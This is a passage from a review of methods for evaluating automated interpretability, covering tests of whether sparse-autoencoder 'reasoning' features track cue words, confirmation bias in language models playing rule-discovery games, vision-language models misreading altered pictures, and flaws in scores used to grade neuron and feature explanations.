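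Counting only the strongest of eight versions favours a positive result, but chance alone would rarely produce one. With 500 texts in each group, a feature with no real response would reach a *d* of 0.2 in less than 1% of cases, even with eight attempts. The main concern is that a feature counts as token-driven if it responds to its words in at least one arrangement, even if it doesn't respond to them in the other seven.

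A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues report no control with random tokens. In the one configuration for which they compared the versions, putting the tokens at the beginning had the largest effect for 70% of features. Three unconnected words make a strange opening, and a feature might respond to that strangeness. Inserting words that are just as common in reasoning but do not activate the feature would show whether it does. If *d* stayed near zero for these words, the response would be specific to the feature's own words.

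The size of the effect also varies more than the class names suggest. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, with the mathematics texts, inserted words produced an average *d* of 1.47, compared with 0.89 for real reasoning. The two values use different standard deviations, but three words evidently had at least as large an effect as a whole passage of reasoning, or one close to it, which is strong evidence that the words are enough to activate many of these features.

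The evidence is weaker in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, for which Ma and colleagues report the activations themselves:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Inserting the words closes 94% of the gap in mean activation between ordinary text and reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. It closes only 36% of the gap in median activation. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means. For a typical candidate feature in this layer, the words seem to explain part of the response and something else in the reasoning texts the rest.

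### Why a sparse autoencoder might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features of this kind. They model the subject model's activity during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

**h** = *A***v** + *b***g**

The direction **v** stands for a cue, such as the word "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text and has strength *A*. The vector **g** stands for everything that differs between reasoning texts. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over *m* other directions, and *b* sets its strength.

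In the model, the autoencoder already has one feature for each direction, and it pays a penalty of λ for every unit of activation. The cheapest solution reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses only λ/2 once. The variable part consists of many small activations, most of which fall below the cutoff when *m* is large. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared size of what survives is at most

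*b*² × √(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*m* / (2*b*)

For example, suppose that *A* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so the autoencoder keeps 64% of the cue's squared size. With 100 other directions, *u* is 2 and at most 5.4% of the variable part survives. With 400, *u* is 4 and less than 0.01% survives. The paper proves a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

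The theorem explains how an autoencoder could discard most of what happens during reasoning and keep a verbal habit. It doesn't show that this happened, because its model assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If reasoning itself had a stable direction in the subject model's activity, the same calculation would predict that the autoencoder keeps that direction too. The experiments have to determine whether such a direction exists. Ma and colleagues call the theorem's model intentionally simplified and use it only as motivation.

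### Counterexamples from a language model

The features classed as context-dependent went on to another test, with up to 20 features from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote texts of two kinds, five of each per round:

- Text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. It counts as a *false positive* if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
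- Paraphrases that keep the reasoning but change its wording. A paraphrase counts as a *false negative* if the activation stays below one-tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum.

The false positives supply *a*(0,1), and the paraphrases are cue-changing edits that supply *a*(1,0). Gemini stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, then classified the feature. None of the 248 features in the main configurations passed as a reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 with high confidence. None of another 117 features from Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models passed either.

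The thresholds are demanding, so a counterexample that meets them is clear. In a strong example, the test showed that "reasoning" is plainly the wrong label for feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. The feature responds to the opening "First, I need to", and it was just as active on a text about unlocking a front door as on a sum about marbles. When Gemini rewrote the marble sum without that opening, the feature stopped activating, although the new version still added 7 and 2 to get 9.

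Other counterexamples are less convincing. Gemini's text for feature 14872, about checking a car's tyres, describes looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre looks low. Another text, for feature 4510, describes a prisoner planning an escape through a ventilation shaft. The study counts both as text without reasoning, but a reader could fairly call them practical reasoning, in which case the features' responses are consistent with detecting reasoning.

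Some paraphrases have the opposite fault of removing the reasoning. In one of the originals for feature 1123, a writer considers which areas of AI have advanced lately. Gemini's version only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so the lack of activation doesn't show that the feature failed to detect any reasoning. The feature's label is still doubtful, because the feature also didn't activate on a subtraction problem that Gemini had paraphrased fairly. But the test requires only three false negatives per feature, and it counts unfair paraphrases the same as fair ones.

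### What zero out of 248 can establish

Three counterexamples refute the label "reasoning" only in its strict sense. The number of rounds gives some idea of how easily Gemini produced them. Ma and colleagues report it for 153 features, not 248, and don't explain why. Three-quarters of these finished within two rounds, so Gemini needed at most ten attempts at each kind of counterexample to get three. If a feature failed on only 5% of such texts, ten attempts would produce three or more failures about 1% of the time. Failures were therefore common among texts written to cause them. How often they occur in ordinary writing, or in paraphrases not designed to keep the feature inactive, is unknown.

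The study also includes no feature with an undisputed label, which could have shown that passing is possible. Without one, a score of zero could mean that no candidate tracks reasoning or that the test rejects everything. If the test always recognized a true reasoning feature and the 248 candidates were an independent random sample, zero passes would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 1.2% of such candidates are true reasoning features. If the test recognized only one true feature in ten, the limit would be about 12%. If it recognized none, zero passes would set no limit.

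Researchers could supply the missing comparison by building an artificial unit designed to track reasoning. Its activation would be the average score that several careful readers, or a separate language model, give a text for how much reasoning it contains. Gemini would then try to find three counterexamples of each kind, as it did for the SAE features. If it succeeded, the criteria would be too strict or the counterexamples unfair.

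The order of the two tests also matters. A *d* of 0.2 was enough to classify a feature as weakly token-driven, and the 255 of 1,400 candidates in that class never received the paraphrase test. A feature that responds mainly to reasoning but also slightly to the word "therefore" would have dropped out, and such features may be the most promising to test further.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B while it answered difficult questions. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the degradations were large. Accuracy on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Guessing would give 25%, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. This result neither supports nor undermines the label "reasoning".

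The researchers limit their conclusion to individual features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text. They do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many features. A researcher could apply the same tests to the second possibility by training a simple classifier to recognize reasoning from all the features together, then measuring its score on the text about the front door and the reworded marble sum.

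## Confirmation bias in the model that runs the tests

Ma and colleagues had Gemini write texts designed to prove each explanation wrong, and it often succeeded within two rounds. An agent that chooses its own tests may seldom try to disprove an explanation. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Psychologists have long studied it with a game in which players guess the rule behind three numbers, and researchers now test language models with versions of that game.

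### Wason's game and positive tests

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. Participants proposed other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. These are positive tests, meaning sets that fit the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every such test would get a yes and none could expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that set follows the rule but doesn't fit the guess.

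Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize Wason's results in *Failing to Falsify*. Six participants named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Wason checked whether each set a participant proposed was compatible with their current guess. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 (about 64 incompatible sets in every 100) among people whose first answer was right and 0.24 (about 19 in every 100) among people whose first answer was wrong.

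Positive testing is not always a mistake. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a general habit of positive testing. Whether the habit does harm depends on how the explanation compares with the truth. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) work through the possible cases in *FALSIFYBENCH*. For a unit, the comparison is between the inputs the explanation covers and the inputs that activate the unit.

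| The explanation is | Example | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "Dogs", for a unit that responds to all fur | A response to something the explanation excludes |
| Too broad | "Contractions with n't", for a feature that responds only to "can't" | No response to something the explanation covers |
| Partly overlapping | "Dogs", once hairless dogs count too | Either result |
| Entirely wrong | "Cars", for a unit that responds to fur | Either result |

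SAGE's positive tests worked on the "can't" feature because the original label was too broad. The same tests would fail on a unit that responds to fur but is labelled "dogs", because every ordinary picture of a dog would seem to confirm the label. Only pictures of other furry things, or of a rare hairless dog, could refute it.

Testing a picture without a dog may not distinguish "dogs" from "fur". A picture of a red bus, for example, produces no response, which both labels predict. If 2% of pictures without dogs contain fur, ten of them chosen at random would include a furry one only 18% of the time. A picture of a cat would refute "dogs", but the agent might then settle on "furry animals", another familiar label that is too narrow. Refuting that label would take a picture of a fur coat or rug.

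### Finding rules about numbers

Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version of Wason's game. They arranged the rules in groups of four and chose starting numbers that fit every rule in the group. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The test set had 80 games. It used four groups of rules and five sets of starting numbers for each group, with each of the group's four rules in turn as the hidden one. In every game, the model alternated between stating its best guess and testing three numbers, for up to 45 tests.

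The researchers tested eight language models in eleven configurations. Six configurations reasoned in writing before answering: Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and three sizes of Qwen3. The other five answered directly: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

With plain instructions, the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between 12% and 42% of tests could have contradicted a guess that was too narrow. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models with higher ratios generally found the rule more often, in both the reasoning and the direct configurations.

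The ratio explains only part of the difference. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The success rate also rose and the ratio also fell in the two smaller Qwen3 models. Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or inferring more from each answer.

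The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick one feature of an example and test a set of numbers with the opposite feature. *Dual-Goal* tells it to find two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't, and replaces "yes" and "no" with the neutral names DAX and MED. The table gives simple averages across the configurations.

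| Instruction | Reasoning: rule found | Reasoning: ratio | Direct: rule found | Direct: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches the average of the two instructions in the reasoning configurations. Across all eleven configurations, the average rose from about 32% to 39%, and Dual-Goal made the direct configurations worse. In QwQ-32B, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 50% to 59%, but the ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37, so even an instruction that helps may not work mainly by increasing the number of incompatible tests.

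For the last mitigation, the researchers collected the tests that a model chose under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to choose such tests without the instruction. Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 59% when trained on tests from the 32B model.

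Some of this improvement carried over to a different game, in which the player places objects on a machine to discover which ones switch it on. Qwen3-32B's success there rose from 57% to 77% after training on the number game. The 8B model's rose only from 32% to 34% after training on its own tests, which could easily be chance. Giving the 32B model the Think-in-Opposites instruction in the new game instead worked better, with 86% success.

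### Finding categories of words

Bertolazzi and colleagues' study uses a word game designed so that first guesses will usually be too narrow. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and proposes only more vertebrates will always be told that they fit the rule. It has to try an invertebrate, such as an insect, to find out that the rule is broader.

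The researchers ran 100 games with each of 12 language models. One instance of the model played, and a second instance, the oracle, judged the proposed words. The player had up to 20 turns and stated a hypothesis with every test. It could submit a final answer at any point and continue if the oracle rejected it.

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without it, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41%. The smallest models, Qwen3.5-9B (21%) and GPT-5-Nano (12%), used extended reasoning but still scored below every model without it.

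Bertolazzi and colleagues define confirmation bias as the share of a player's tests that are positive. This share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, its rank correlation with success was −0.78. In a regression on all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share was associated with about a third lower odds of success. At that rate, a player that would otherwise win half its games would win about 40%.

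These results are correlations, and they arise partly because the game rewards tests outside the player's current hypothesis. GPT-5-Mini was used to compare that hypothesis with the hidden rule at each test, to check that the design worked as intended. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. A player that refutes a bad hypothesis must still think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B chose tests that refuted its hypothesis 59% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, but GPT-5.2-Chat found more rules.

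Many failures began with the hypotheses. In 23 of its 25 failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point proposed a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. This is the opposite of a rationalized explanation, because the model replaced a familiar concept with a superficial cue. But failed games last longer, and the model may turn to spelling only after running out of better hypotheses.

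Wrong answers from the oracle appeared to matter little. In the regression, games with a recorded oracle error had 0.89 times the odds of success, but the uncertainty range included both no effect and a reduction of about a third. A human annotator had checked only one test and one final answer per game, so some games without a recorded error must have contained errors elsewhere. For example, if an oracle is wrong 10% of the time and judges ten tests per game, 65% of games will contain at least one error, but checking one test per game will find an error in only 10% of games. Such misclassification would make the harm from wrong feedback look smaller than it is. The researchers also did not plant any false answers, so the result is little evidence of how an agent would perform if its tools were systematically wrong.

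### Comparing the two games

A ratio *r* reported by Jhaveri and colleagues converts to 1/(1 + *r*) in Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure, the share of tests that are positive. With plain instructions, 58% to 88% of tests in the number game were positive. The strongest models in the word game used a far smaller share of positive tests. These models are also newer, so their lower bias could reflect progress in the models as well as the change from numbers to words.

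In both studies, models that tested cases outside their current guess tended to succeed more often. The results differ on reasoning. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models made their tests more confirmatory in the number game, but the strongest reasoning models in the word game ran the fewest positive tests. The number game better isolates the effect of reasoning because it compared the same underlying models with reasoning on and off.

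Jhaveri and colleagues changed the instructions, which gives causal evidence that a prompt can help, but they did not track whether each guess was too narrow or too broad. Some of their hidden rules are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and for these a positive test can refute a broader guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues tracked whether the guess was too narrow or too broad at every test, but they did not try to change the players' behaviour.

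### Where expectations enter an experiment

An agent's expectations can affect which hypotheses it proposes, which tests it chooses and how it interprets the results. The games mainly measure the choice of tests. Their yes-or-no answers leave little room for misinterpretation, whereas a unit's activation can be moderate and a generated picture can be ambiguous.

Each of the three problems can be identified by different evidence. If an agent studying the fur unit never mentions fur, the problem lies in its hypotheses. If it mentions fur but makes only pictures of dogs, the problem lies in its tests. If it generates a fur rug, the unit responds, and the agent describes the rug as a sleeping dog, the problem lies in its interpretation. SAIA's lower scores on reversed dependencies could come from any of the three.

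*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of misinterpretation. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things and asked five vision-language models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The pictures included 68 mammals with five legs, 23 birds with three, shoes with an extra stripe in an Adidas-like logo, and flags with a star or stripe added or removed. They discarded pictures in which the change was unclear.

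All five models answered perfectly on unaltered pictures. On altered ones, they counted legs correctly 2% of the time, the elements of logos 6% and the stars or stripes of flags 9%. Accuracy averaged 17% across all seven kinds of picture, but that includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. On the six counting tasks alone, it averaged about 11%. Overall, 76% of answers matched the one the researchers had predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

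A simple classifier reading the output of vision encoders, the parts of such models that process the picture, got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time, so the information needed was apparently available. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background helps the model recognize a familiar subject, which then prompts the usual answer. Asking the models to double-check helped only slightly.

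An interpretability agent may therefore not see its own edit. Suppose it has an editor shave a dog, and the fur unit's activation drops to 1.2. If the agent still sees an ordinary furry dog, it will record that fur failed to activate the unit and may reject the right explanation. Vo and colleagues tested legs and stripes, not fur, and their models date from 2025, so the error rates may not apply to a current agent. But *MissingBench-Verified* found a similar error with missing parts.

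Image generators can make the same mistake. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. An agent that relies on its instruction will wrongly conclude that it tested five rings, while one that looks at the picture will correctly see four. When the generator does draw five, the instruction is accurate, but the agent may misread the picture. An agent that writes its own test texts avoids this problem.

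### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The four main remedies are to consider rival hypotheses, require disconfirming tests, use an observer who does not know the hypothesis, and record predictions in advance. Most of the direct evidence comes from rule games.

| Remedy | Rule games | Interpretability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses | Higher success with a list of candidates, but in an easier game | Little change in SAGE's scores with more starting explanations |
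| Required disconfirming tests | Gains of 12 to 15 points with reasoning, mixed results without | Modest gain for SAIA from a package of changes |
| Observer who does not know the hypothesis | Not needed, since answers are yes or no | Part of MAIA, with no separate estimate in its main comparisons |
| Predictions recorded in advance | No comparison, since players always state a hypothesis first | Part of SAIA's self-evaluation, with no separate estimate |

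Positive testing can be more useful when an agent considers rival hypotheses. A fur rug is a positive test of "fur" and a disconfirming test of "dogs", so an agent that considers both has a reason to generate one. In a side experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of compatible rules and told them that all were equally likely. With plain instructions, the models' ratios rose to between 0.55 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the main games, and they found the rule 69% to 79% of the time. But the list also made the game much easier. Each model had five guesses, and with 12 candidates, five different guesses would include the right rule 42% of the time without any testing.

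A list of hypotheses helps only if it includes the right cue. If every hypothesis names a kind of animal, the agent has no reason to generate an image of a rug. A separate model that is shown the exemplars and told to propose only textures, colours, backgrounds and words would be more likely to supply the missing hypothesis.

**Required disconfirming tests** have the strongest support, but the instruction has to produce informative tests. An agent told to think in opposites could replace the dog with a car, which would also remove the fur, so the test couldn't show which one mattered. SAIA's self-evaluation comes closest to testing this remedy on an interpretability task, because half of its pictures omit the attribute SAIA named. But SAIA was also prompted to reconsider its conclusion and had more rounds than the agent without reflection, so the disconfirming pictures may explain only part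 of the improvement in its descriptions.

MAIA can call on a blind observer to guard against misinterpretation that comes from the agent's hypothesis. This should help when an editor has left a bow tie in place and the agent expects it to be gone. A blind observer cannot remove expectations that come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues' models were not testing a hypothesis, and they still reported four legs. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered accuracy by only another two to six points. Asking about one cropped region, or using separate software to detect or count the feature, would be a better check on unusual edits.

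**Recording predictions** prevents an agent from reinterpreting a result after seeing it. Players in both games had to state a hypothesis before testing it, and many still chose mostly positive tests, so writing a hypothesis down does not by itself improve the choice of tests. It is more likely to help when results are a matter of degree. For example, an agent might predict an activation above 6 for a furry dog and below 2 for a fur rug. If the rug then produced a 7, the agent could not call that "partial" support for "dogs". SAGE's rules allow that kind of judgment.

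People who interpret models face some of the same problems. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, 2018) discussed 20 biases that could distort how people understand machine-learned rules, along with possible remedies. They drew on results from psychology and called for experiments specific to machine learning.

SAIA's reversed test models would suit such an experiment with agents. Researchers could test one remedy at a time, hold the number of tests constant and record whether the agent ever proposed the planted attribute, how many of its tests could have refuted its current explanation, and whether its descriptions of the pictures agreed with an independent check. These measurements would help distinguish an agent that never considers men in aprons, and so needs better hypotheses, from one that generates pictures of them but reports seeing women,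 and so needs a better way of reading its pictures.

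## Scores that a wrong explanation can pass

Researchers score an agent's final label regardless of which experiments it ran. Most scores compare inputs that contain both the claimed concept and its cues with inputs that contain neither. For the invented dog units, that difference is *a*(1,1) − *a*(0,0), which equals 7.5 for all four units, although "dogs" is the right label for only one.

A wrong explanation can do well on MAIA's score, which is the gap in activation between exciting and neutral pictures. The same is true of a test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), in which a language model writes five texts that should activate a feature and five neutral ones. The explanation counts as faithful if the first five have a higher average activation, by any margin. For a feature that is often active, an unrelated label would pass about half the time. *DECODE* describes the usual scores for existing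 text as comparing activating examples with randomly sampled non-activating ones. SAIA's predictiveness score is stricter, because all of its pictures contain the object and only the attribute varies.

### The Activation Rate

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a score with no contrasting inputs at all. Their system, SIEVE, labels neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers in three stages:

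1. *Select.* SIEVE records a neuron's activations on a large set of photographs. It keeps the neuron if the 99th percentile is more than ten times the median, and collects the 20 photographs with the strongest activations.
2. *Hypothesize.* It crops each photograph to the region that activates the neuron most and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.
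3. *Verify.* An image generator makes pictures from each phrase, and SIEVE counts how many activate the neuron strongly.

The count gives the score:

Activation Rate = (generated pictures with an activation above *T*) / (all generated pictures)

The threshold *T* is the level that only 1% of the photographs exceed. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" scored 0.98 and a phrase about small round beards scored 0.26, so SIEVE kept the first and dropped the second.

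In ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean Activation Rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best rival method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of that lead comes from SIEVE's verification stage, which discards every label that scores below the average. Averaging only the rest raises the mean however good or bad the labels are. For example, four labels with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 average 0.6, but the two above that average have a mean of 0.85. Without the verification stage, SIEVE's mean was 72.9%. This is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's, although SIEVE's selection stage also leaves out neurons that are hard to label.

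The invented units show that a wrong label can get a high Activation Rate. Suppose that 1% of the photographs show furry dogs and the rest show neither dogs nor fur, with the same standard deviations as before (3.0 for dogs and 1.0 for the rest). If responses follow bell curves, *T* is about 3.7. An image generator asked for a dog almost always draws a furry one, so about 92% of its pictures will produce responses above *T* in each of the four units, including unit A, which responds to fur. Pictures of fur without a dog would produce responses above *T* in unit A only 87% of the time, so the wrong label, "dog", would score slightly higher than the right one, "fur".

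Ji and colleagues describe neuron 37 of a vision transformer as responding to "Short Dense Coat", and criticize rival methods for coarse labels such as "Dog". They may be right, but the Activation Rate can't show it if the image generator draws a dog when given "Short Dense Coat" and a short dense coat when given "Dog". They also silenced a ResNet-50 neuron that they associate with cats' eyes, which mainly made the classifier worse at recognizing cats. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for recognizing cats, but not that it responds to their eyes, because silencing a neuron for cat fur would have the same effect.

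The threshold can also give a correct label a low score. If 10% of the photographs showed dogs, at most a tenth of those dog photographs could exceed *T*. A perfect dog detector would then score about 10% on generated images of dogs similar to those in the photographs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, analyse 18 metrics in a common framework. They class the Activation Rate, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, as a form of precision. Recall is the share of activating inputs that have the concept. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and have the concept by the number that do either.

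| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog", and recall cannot distinguish it from the broader "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues designed two checks for these failures. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other adds extra labels. A metric passes a check if its score falls. Only five metrics passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean activation difference, the family in which they place MAIA's score, failed.

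They call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and the fur unit shows why. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 100 furry dogs, two hairless dogs and three furry objects without dogs. For a unit that responds to all fur and nothing else, "fur" has an IoU of 1.00 and "dogs" has an IoU of 100/105, or 0.95. The metric ranks the labels correctly, but only five photographs distinguish them, so a few annotation mistakes could reverse the order. A better metric cannot make up for having so few photographs that show fur without dogs or dogs without fur.

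### Unrelated inputs and near misses

A near miss is an input that shares the cue but lacks the claimed concept, such as a fur rug. If near misses replaced the unrelated pictures, the score for "dogs" would fall from 7.5 to 0.9 for unit A and to 0.6 for unit D. Units B and C would both score 7.0, so telling them apart would still require pictures of hairless dogs.

Some recent text studies include harder negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each feature on 20 passages that activate it, ten others with zero activation, and ten near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages that do not activate the feature but do activate another feature with a similar direction. Such passages can expose a label that is too broad.

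These negatives are much less useful against a label like "dogs" for the fur unit, because researchers select them for *not* activating the feature. A fur rug activates the unit, so it could appear only among the activating examples, and it would count against "dogs" only if the sample happened to include it. To catch a rationalized explanation, researchers have to choose near misses by their content, before they know how the unit responds.

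### High scores without the explanation

The format of a test can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored results from fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of these passages peak on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. Guessing would score 0.5.

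Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to infer its version. When the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random, the rule's score fell to 0.880, and it no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the test runs. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

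These results do not show that the language models used the shortcuts. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items for each model, and the models rarely followed it on those items. Their scores may well reflect the explanations, but the scores alone cannot prove it. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule beside every score and repeating the test with explanations shuffled among features. On ordinary text without the position cue, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the real explanations.

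A shuffled explanation's score marks the bottom of the scale, and the ceiling that Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected in the SPAR project would mark the top. A wrong explanation can easily score above the bottom. For the fur unit, "dogs" would be wrong but would still score far higher than "buses" or "legal citations".

### Agreement with experts

Another way to evaluate an agent is to compare its explanations with those that experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this with *circuits*, sets of components inside a language model that together perform a task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In the best-known task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers collected six published circuit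 analyses. The circuits had 8 to 64 components, which the experts had sorted into two to seven groups by function.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. In each round it read the previous results, stated three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could see which tokens a head attends to, check which words the model's intermediate states favour, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions.

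The agent's explanations often matched the right description, but the agent did only about as well as a one-pass version in which Claude received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. The matching is also lenient because GPT-5 chose from a short list, so an explanation only had to be closer to the right description than to the others. In a task with two groups, random matching would succeed about half the time.

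Some of the experts' descriptions were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, the researchers checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

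Claude had also memorized some of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. In a task about which object is in which box, Claude could guess a procedure similar to the published one. The memorization was easy to miss because the agent never mentioned recognizing the IOI task and seldom used the published terms.

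When the researchers mixed the IOI results with shuffled copies, accuracy changed little while the shuffled share was low and fell substantially once it exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore cannot explain the agent's performance. The stable accuracy at lower shares is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been relying on memory or recovering the real pattern from what remained of it.

Even without memorization, agreement between an agent and experts is strong evidence that an answer is right only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an expert and an agent are each right 80% of the time, and otherwise each picks one of five wrong answers with equal probability. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and are still right only 80% of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely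 to be independent when the agent's language model has learned from the experts' papers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a score that uses no expert descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers separately exchanged the weights that determine which positions a head attends to and those that determine what it copies, then averaged the two changes in output to get a distance between the heads. A *silhouette score* then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The table gives average scores for five of the tasks.

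| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, and neither was consistently better. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. In the fifth, the Pythia task, the correlation was 0.03.

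The silhouette score depends on the model's behaviour, so an explanation cannot raise it just by matching what experts believe. But the score measures only the grouping. If an agent correctly grouped three heads and then described all three wrongly, it would get the same score as if its descriptions were right.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, a standard analysis identified regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that experiment, recommends a similar control for AI by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

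Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so with SAE features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
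- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared

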